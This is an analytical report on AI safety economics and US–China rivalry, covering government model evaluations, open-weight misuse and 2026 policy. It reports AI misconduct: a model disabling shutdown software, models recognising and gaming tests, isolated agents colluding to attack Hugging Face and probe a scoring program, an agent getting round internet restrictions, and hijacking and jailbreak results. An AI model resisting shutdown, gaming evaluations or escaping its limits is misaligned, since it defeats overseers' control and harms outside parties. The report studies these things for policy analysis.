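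A notice of this kind would show where a model came from, but not how well it works. A company that had tested a Chinese model thoroughly and ran it on American servers would have to post one, while a company with an untested American model would not. The policy could therefore favor American suppliers regardless of how well their models work, and give neither country's developers a reason to reduce errors.

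### Safeguards that protect other people

Buyers have little reason to pay for public safety and may even pay to avoid it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with online AI models, but they blocked the work. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

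The blocked requests were legitimate. An investigator studying an attack may have to ask many of the same questions as someone planning one, and a filter that cannot tell them apart will block both. The safeguard may have protected other people from attackers, but its developer lost a customer because of it. This is only one case, and the Atlantic Council based its description on preliminary accounts, but other security companies could easily have the same problem.

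Buyers also like open-weight models because they can modify them, which makes misuse easier. Airbnb values being able to adapt a model to its own data and needs, but others can use the same access to train the safeguards away. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, used open-weight models in their products. The survey doesn't show that any of them wanted weaker safeguards. They could have chosen the models for cost or privacy without thinking about misuse, but their choice would still reward developers who release weights.

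A government might pay for public safety on its citizens' behalf. The House chairmen are alarmed that anyone can download a Zhipu model with strong hacking abilities and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. But banning such models from federal offices would mainly protect those offices. Zhipu would lose a few sales, and attackers could still download the model just as easily.

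## Hidden defects and harm to people outside the sale

Buyers who want a safe model may still not get one, because a model that will make dangerous mistakes can look exactly like one that won't. Better tests could help buyers tell the two apart, but they would do much less for people outside the sale, such as patients at a hospital that someone attacks with the same model, because the buyer gains little by protecting them.

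### The market for lemons

In his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how hidden defects can ruin a market. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon, meaning one that keeps breaking down, but the buyer does not, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell for so little. As they withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

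AI suppliers can also choose how good their product is. Suppose a safe medical assistant costs 60 to supply and is worth 100 to the health ministry. An unsafe one costs 30 but is worth only 40, because its mistakes will cause expected losses of 60. The two look alike in a demonstration, so the ministry will pay no more than the average worth of the assistants on the market:

| Share of assistants that are safe | Most the ministry will pay | Safe supplier's profit | Unsafe supplier's profit |
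|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 1/4 | 55 | −5 | 25 |
| None | 40 | – | 10 |

When half the assistants are safe, a safe supplier makes a profit, but it would earn 30 more by cutting safety. As suppliers cut safety, the price falls. Once fewer than a third of the assistants are safe, the remaining safe suppliers lose money and leave. The ministry ends up with an unsafe assistant, even though it would have paid up to 100 for a safe one that cost 60.

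The theory applies only if suppliers know more than buyers, and in AI they often seem to. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, in which case they know results their customers don't. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, though the leading ones have published safety reports for some major models.

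In theory, if developers of safe models published their safety results, buyers could assume that models without published results are unsafe. The popularity of Chinese models suggests that few buyers do this.

Some defects appear only in circumstances a buyer would not think to test. The American security company CrowdStrike reported one in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 often wrote code as well as other leading models of the time, but its code became less secure when prompts included certain harmless-looking words connected with politically sensitive topics. Such a flaw could be accidental or deliberate, but a programmer who tried the model on ordinary tasks would probably miss it in either case.

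Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the usual remedies. A guarantee would work well in the example. If a supplier promises to cover all losses from its assistant's mistakes, the ministry will pay up to 100 for either product. The safe supplier then earns 100 − 60 = 40, and the unsafe one earns 100 − 30 − 60 = 10. But open-weight licences usually disclaim any warranty, and a developer that gives its model away gets no money from the customer to pay claims.

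### What government tests have found

Governments can also test models and publish the results. CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, released its best-known comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

One test measured hijacking, in which an attacker tries to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. Another test used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. R1-0528 then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for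 the American models.

The ministry needs information like the hijacking result, because its assistant will read documents that strangers send. The jailbreak result matters more to people a user might attack.

CAISI's later evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, was more favourable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these results:

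| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Hijacking, with the most effective of 31 public attacks | No successful attack |
| Hijacking, with attacks adapted to each model | It held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than closed American ones |
| 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | It refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| 10 tasks in building tools to exploit software flaws, with no openly malicious purpose | It never refused |
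| Sensitive questions about biology | It answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |

A ministry that judged GLM-5.2 by DeepSeek's results from the previous year would have been wrong about how well GLM-5.2 resists known hijacking attacks. The two evaluations show that a model's being Chinese is a poor guide to how it will behave. They don't measure how much Chinese models improved in between, because CAISI tested different models in each.

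CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run online, and GLM-5.2 without any. The comparison is fair for a customer who downloads GLM-5.2 and adds no filters, but it may be wrong for one who uses Zhipu's own online service, which CAISI did not test.

CAISI dated its report July 8, about three weeks after Zhipu released the model. Testers worked faster on Kimi K3, which Moonshot put online on July 16, 2026, with plans to release the weights by July 27. A week later, on July 23, the UK and US government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only what the model can do in a cyberattack.

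The institutes gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and measured how far it could exploit them. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

They also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, so the result does not show that any of these models could break into a well-guarded company.

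Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes switched off the American models' online filters to measure their full abilities, so the scores show that an American model without its filters would be more dangerous than Kimi K3, but they don't compare the two countries' safeguards. A health ministry would learn almost nothing from these scores about wrong doses.

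Chinese testers have found problems with Chinese models too. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 models on several tests. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

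Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was in a test. This is a growing problem for testers in both countries. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models were close to American ones in this "evaluation awareness" by June 2026, after showing almost none a few months earlier. If a model behaves better during tests than in normal use, a good result may mislead the buyer more than no result.

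### Whether a rival's government is a credible tester

Suppose half of all Chinese models are unsafe, and a neutral tester correctly classifies 90% of the safe models and 90% of the unsafe ones. When this tester calls a model unsafe, it is right 90% of the time. Now suppose an American tester also catches 90% of unsafe models but wrongly calls 60% of safe ones unsafe. Its "unsafe" verdicts are right only 60% of the time (0.45 ÷ 0.75). Its "safe" verdicts are still right 80% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.25), because despite its bias against Chinese models, it rarely calls an unsafe one safe.

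Buyers have some reason to discount CAISI's criticism of Chinese models, because CAISI belongs to the department that runs the American export programme, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". By this reasoning, buyers should give CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 particular weight. CAISI also claims in its summary that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones. It bases this on one American model that cost 35% less on average for similar performance, which is weak evidence about most of the price differences that customers report.

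None of this makes the hijacking figures wrong. CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and it reproduced two of Zhipu's own benchmark scores to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly. But it keeps its hijacking and misuse benchmarks private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly. There is a good reason for this, since private tests are harder to game. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for the government, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name.)

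Some Chinese readers distrust American risk assessments in general. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In an introduction, the Chinese editors argue that American hawks use claims about security threats to lobby for suppressing China. The translated report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. That would help buyers who choose a model soon after its release, but three days would leave time only for narrow tests. The assessments would also cover only Chinese models, which could confirm the editors' suspicions.

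British participation makes the Kimi K3 results more credible, though the United Kingdom is an American ally. Fangcun's criticism of DeepSeek is more convincing than similar criticism from Washington because Fangcun is a Beijing group and has less to gain from it. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

### Official warnings about the rival's products

On April 24, 2026, the State Department sent a cable telling American diplomats around the world to warn foreign governments about Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, it gave two reasons for buyers to care: the distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks, and their developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from them.

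China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Mint, *After DeepSeek V4 launch, US accuses Chinese AI labs*). DeepSeek had earlier said that its V3 model learned from ordinary web pages and that it had not deliberately used outputs from OpenAI's models. In September, US security agencies repeated the accusation of large-scale distillation and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu (Stan 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

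Whether a company copied its model doesn't determine whether the model is safe. A developer could copy an American model's abilities and then add good safeguards, or build a model from scratch and add none. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests, which doesn't fit well with the claim that Chinese developers strip out protections. DeepSeek's weaker results fit the claim better, but a developer that never added protections would get the same results as one that removed them.

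China issued its own warning in July 2026. The National Vulnerability Database, a government cybersecurity platform, said that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. The affected versions date from between April and June, according to Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Alibaba had already told employees that it would ban the tool from July 10.

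*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the warning as an instruction to remove and avoid Anthropic's models. The notice itself was milder, telling users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the code existed. He said it was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and that the company was removing it. Anthropic also pointed out that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). Neither side disputed that Anthropic had been collecting the information, but they disagreed about the code's purpose and about the word "backdoor".

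In this case a rival's government publicised a real defect that the supplier had not disclosed to its users. Competition can help solve the lemons problem this way, because each country gains by exposing what the other's companies hide. However, Anthropic's engineer said the company had already meant to remove the code, and Reddit posts had raised the matter the week before, so the warning may not have caused the change.

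Other warnings contain less that buyers can check. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could help people find and "weaponize" software flaws, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Capable Chinese models could also help people do this.

Both governments may also have commercial motives. MacCarthy compares a possible American ban on Chinese models with the tariffs that protect American carmakers from Chinese electric vehicles. He doubts that other countries would join a boycott now that an American export order has cut off access to an American model. Neither government gains much by publicising a defect that its own country's models share, so buyers are likely to hear least about defects common to both countries' models.

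### Why buyers don't pay to prevent misuse

Suppose the ministry can choose a model with a strict filter against cyberattacks. The filter sometimes blocks legitimate work, which costs the ministry 5 a year. It also prevents expected harm of 50 a year, but only 1 of that would fall on the ministry. The world as a whole gains 45 a year from the filter, but the ministry loses 4.

Economists call this harm to people outside the sale an externality. Better information doesn't remove it. A ministry that knew every figure in the example would still choose the model without the filter, unless it cared about strangers or a law required the filter.

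Published test results may even help attackers, who also have to choose a model. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, says that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful "with very low cyber guardrails". They would like to use Western models too, but those models' safeguards are harder to get round. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 had not seen any attack with the more powerful Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

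Li's comments suggest that safeguards divert some attackers, even when they don't stop them. NDTV also describes hackers who used ChatGPT and Claude Code in attacks, so strict safeguards are not enough on their own.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Open weights increase the harm to people outside the sale because users can train the safeguards away. CAISI treats its misuse results for open-weight models as a lower bound because they measure only how easily a user can misuse the model through prompts.

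Developers also have less reason to build safeguards that users can remove. Suppose a safeguard stops half of the attackers who use a model online, but only a tenth of those who download the model, because the others remove the safeguard. Releasing the weights then cuts the safeguard's benefit to one-fifth, while its cost stays the same. Even a developer that cares about public safety might decide to spend the money elsewhere.

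Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may work better, since a user then has to add it back. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had begun to reduce their models' offensive abilities by late 2026. Xiaojian Li, Fangcun's founder, told them that removing dangerous material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

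Dangerous abilities that first appear in closed models are also reaching open ones sooner. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out.

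Zhipu's next model may have narrowed the gap further. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model was so good at finding software flaws that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the developer's report without naming the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu.

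### Attacks with a DeepSeek model

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described a hacking campaign that used a Chinese model. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of them.

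The group used ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out parts of an attack. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person gave the instructions throughout. AI seems mainly to have let a small team attack many targets at once.

The campaign shows that attackers find a Chinese model useful, but it is weaker evidence against open weights. ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the group could perhaps have used one of those instead. It is also unclear how much the attackers benefited from weak or missing safeguards. To measure the harm from DeepSeek's openness, a researcher would need to know how many organisations the group would have reached with the next best model.

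Someone also used ARTEX and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The banks didn't have to be DeepSeek customers to be attacked this way. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China, not a state group.

The author of ARTEX withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

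### Liability, insurance and reputation

A government can give developers a reason to protect strangers by making them pay for the harm their models cause. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 and prevents harm of 50. A developer that must compensate every victim will install it. But if victims can trace only one attack in ten to the model, the safeguard saves the developer only 5 in compensation, so leaving it out is cheaper. The second model used in the VAPOR PANDA campaign has not been identified, which suggests that tracing will often be difficult.

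Courts would also have to divide the blame between the developer, whoever removed the safeguards, and the attacker. A victim might win and still collect nothing from a foreign company with no local assets. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by treating software as a product and letting injured people claim against the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. This could help a patient who took a wrong dose, but probably not a hospital whose attacker had downloaded a free model.

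Insurers could reward safety by charging less to cover a model that did well in tests. The ministry could then use the premium to gauge a risk that it cannot judge itself. But the ministry's insurer has no reason to charge more for weak safeguards against misuse, since the ministry would not have to compensate the victims. The hospital's insurer would pay for the damage but has no contract with the ministry or the developer. Insurers may also be reluctant to cover a flaw that could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

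A bad reputation is more likely to reduce a company's sales when customers fear that they will be the next victims than when the victims are strangers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release on October 17, weeks after the Korean breaches. This is only a weak test, because many customers may not have known by then that the attacker had used a DeepSeek model. Sales after CrowdStrike's later findings would be a better test.

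### What defenders gain from open weights

Open weights also have security benefits, including making it easier to test for hidden defects. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers without Zhipu's permission. A developer can't change a downloaded copy after the test, as it could with a model it hosts online. Openness can therefore help a buyer find out how safe a model is, even though it makes misuse harder to prevent. However, developers rarely publish the training data, and nobody can reliably find a hidden trigger by looking at the weights.

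Defenders can also use open models on confidential material and on malicious code that online models refuse to analyse, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running an open model themselves must also control access and monitor use. A large security company can do this more easily than a health ministry.

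Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would prevent much misuse once capable models are freely available. His argument is strongest for abilities that open models already have. When only a closed model has an ability, restricting access for a few months still gives defenders time to find and repair their weaknesses. Open-model developers can offer some of the same protection by warning organisations before they release the weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. But a small hospital may take longer to repair a flaw than an attacker takes to find it.

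## What rivalry with China has done to safety in the United States

Holding back a capable model gives defenders time to repair their systems, but the developer loses sales and its country may lose part of its lead. American officials and companies faced this choice repeatedly between December 2025 and December 2026 and did not always choose the same way. China is a cause of a decision only if the decision would have been different had Chinese AI been years behind. Statements by the people responsible are some evidence of this, but a politician can cite China to defend something he wanted anyway, and a company can respond to Chinese competitors without mentioning them.

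### The order that Trump cancelled

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled an executive order on pre-release testing of frontier models hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to Sheehan's *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026).

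Trump signed a weaker order on June 2. It gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from a reported 90 in the draft, according to Quaggin's *Trump’s AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the results determine whether the order covers it. Participation is voluntary for developers. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory licence or permit. News reports usually count the 30 days back from a model's public release, but Taft counts them back from its earlier release to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access so that they can protect their systems.

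This is the clearest case of rivalry with China lowering safety. Trump named China when he made the decision, which meant up to 60 fewer days of safety testing per model. But he also talked about jobs, and said the order "could have been a blocker". American companies had also spent years telling Washington that it was in a race. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president "America Must Win the AI War". If Trump feared China partly because American companies had encouraged him to, both the rivalry and the lobbying contributed to the decision.

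The June order was, however, a step towards more testing compared with the policy before May. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Several experts in deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) connect the order with Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that spring. So an American model seems to have prompted the order, and fear of losing the lead over China then weakened it.

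The same experts disagree about how much the order will achieve. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council thinks a developer could easily rush a model to market instead of waiting for the government. Her colleague Will LaRivee points out that Anthropic and OpenAI already ran such tests themselves. Raul Brens notes that Washington took about two months to respond to Mythos, and asks whether 30 days will be long enough. Jen Roberts expects the classified tests to show the government what new models can do in an attack, giving it an advantage over other countries. Competition with China therefore gives a government a reason to test models even if it cares little about safety.

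Sheehan rejects the premise behind the cancellation, because Chinese companies largely caught up under rules far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order.

### The order against state laws

The administration had already used the China argument against state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to sue states over "onerous" AI laws, the Commerce Department to list laws to challenge, and all agencies to look for grants they could withhold. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that developers might lose the race with China if they had to follow different rules in different states, according to *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025).

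The order names only Colorado's law, which mostly concerns discrimination. Bateman and colleagues also expected the administration to scrutinise California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with frontier models. Public safety could suffer most if the administration succeeded against those two laws.

So far the order has achieved little. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who worked on the analysis, said the order "doesn't really do anything by itself" apart from putting political pressure on Congress and the states. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, and in June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). New York still went ahead with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

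The order also had motives unrelated to China. Jon Bateman says it was meant to reduce Democratic states' influence over the industry as well as to help American companies compete. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, wherever their competitors are. In March 2025 OpenAI asked Congress to protect it from 781 state bills. By December it was proposing its own California rule on companion chatbots, so it apparently did not object to state rules that it had written.

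### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also invoked a lead when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Its new condition is a significant lead over its competitors, wherever they are, but the closest ones are American. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating the frontier and doubts that anyone else will catch up.

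Anthropic would probably have dropped the pledge without any pressure from China. Chinese competition would matter to the pledge only if OpenAI, Google and the other American developers fell further behind Anthropic than the best Chinese developer. For example, if OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic and the best Chinese developer is six months behind, Anthropic's lead is one month, and it would still be one month if every Chinese developer closed.

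OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment.

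This clause does not name China either, but a Chinese company could easily trigger it. If a Chinese open-weight model could already help people carry out serious cyberattacks, OpenAI could argue that its own filters no longer prevented much harm. Because OpenAI has to announce any such change, outsiders could see which competitor it blamed.

### Limits on models that can hack

American companies have also made some sacrifices to restrict their most dangerous models. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. It did this before the June order and, as deBlanc-Knowles points out, had to invent the process. OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's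 full abilities.

The government went further in June and used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for about three weeks. Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards (Zimmermann, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, 2026).

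The added safeguards probably helped public safety, but the sudden loss of access hurt supplier trust.

A government that cared only about exports would not have taken one of its country's best products off the foreign market. The decision fits the security argument, but the government may not have feared Chinese attackers in particular, because criminals and other governments could misuse the same models. Washington might well have done the same if China had no AI industry.

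### The incidents of summer 2026

From July 11 to 13, 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had been able to use a shared message board for months during training, and the company noticed only after the attack.

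On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then slowed some of their work:

- On August 18 OpenAI said that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.
- On August 31 Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.
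- In late September OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that got round internet restrictions on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.
- OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

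The incidents best explain these decisions, because the pauses followed within weeks and applied to the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong. Public alarm may have added pressure in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned about the dangers. Alberto says that safety concerns went mainstream after that, but the resignation came too late to explain the pauses in August.

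Competition did not prevent the pauses. OpenAI gave up an important release while Chinese companies kept bringing out new models. This counts against the strongest version of the argument that competition lowers safety, which holds that competition keeps any company from stopping while others continue. However, the August pause lasted only two weeks, less than a tenth of a six-month lead, so OpenAI lost little of its advantage over Chinese developers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop, because a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product.

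### Amodei's limit on caution

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also feared that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

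Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted to slow progress rather than halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time on safety research.

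But Amodei also argued that American companies can safely slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. A Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). He thinks that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he expects they would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

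An example with invented speeds shows what this limit means. Suppose the United States leads by six months and Chinese developers keep working at their present speed:

| Speed of American companies | Lead lost each year | Time until the lead is gone | Extra time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the present speed | 3 months | 2 years | 6 months |
| Half the present speed | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |

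American companies can gain only as much time as their lead over China, however they spread the slowdown. By Amodei's own rule, a lead of about six months does not allow the year or two he wants, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

He therefore also wants the United States to widen its lead. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already called for tighter export controls in July.

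However, much of the extra time from these measures might come after Amodei thinks the industry will need it. He believes they could widen the lead over the next three to five years, as Kumari reports, but he expects the dangerous swarm within a year.

### Objections to widening the lead

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals. A gap in one capability, such as cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect, would matter more than overall rank. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume that it will obey whichever country is ahead.

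He adds that a large American lead could itself be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development while they still could.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express raises another objection, using a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the situation that Amodei seems to fear, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the article, this situation ends in the model when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and a smaller supply of chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, Washington should tell Beijing much more about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's essay discusses this idea in one sentence and chip controls in three paragraphs.

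The measures would also be hard to carry out. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American weapons need, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components. The November rule on rented computing has since partly closed one gap Amodei complained about.

Trying to widen the lead may also make Amodei's third step harder. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and that China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told NDTV's source that Beijing would like Washington to remove export controls if it wants cooperation on AI, but Amodei's plan would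 keep them.

Some critics object to Amodei being the one to make this argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on AI progress or on Chinese competitors could help keep it ahead. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make him wrong.

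The Trump administration shared this fear but drew the opposite conclusion. Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify whether it kept a promise, so the United States should not slow down and "hand the whole ball game to China". Amodei sees the American lead as time the country can use to work on safety, but Trump wants to protect the lead. Qian argues that officials who want to protect it may never consider it large enough to use for safety.

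Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present speed. This may be its weakest part, because if ChinaTalk's argument is right, slower American progress would slow them too.

### What American companies copied from one another

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, Alberto reports. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

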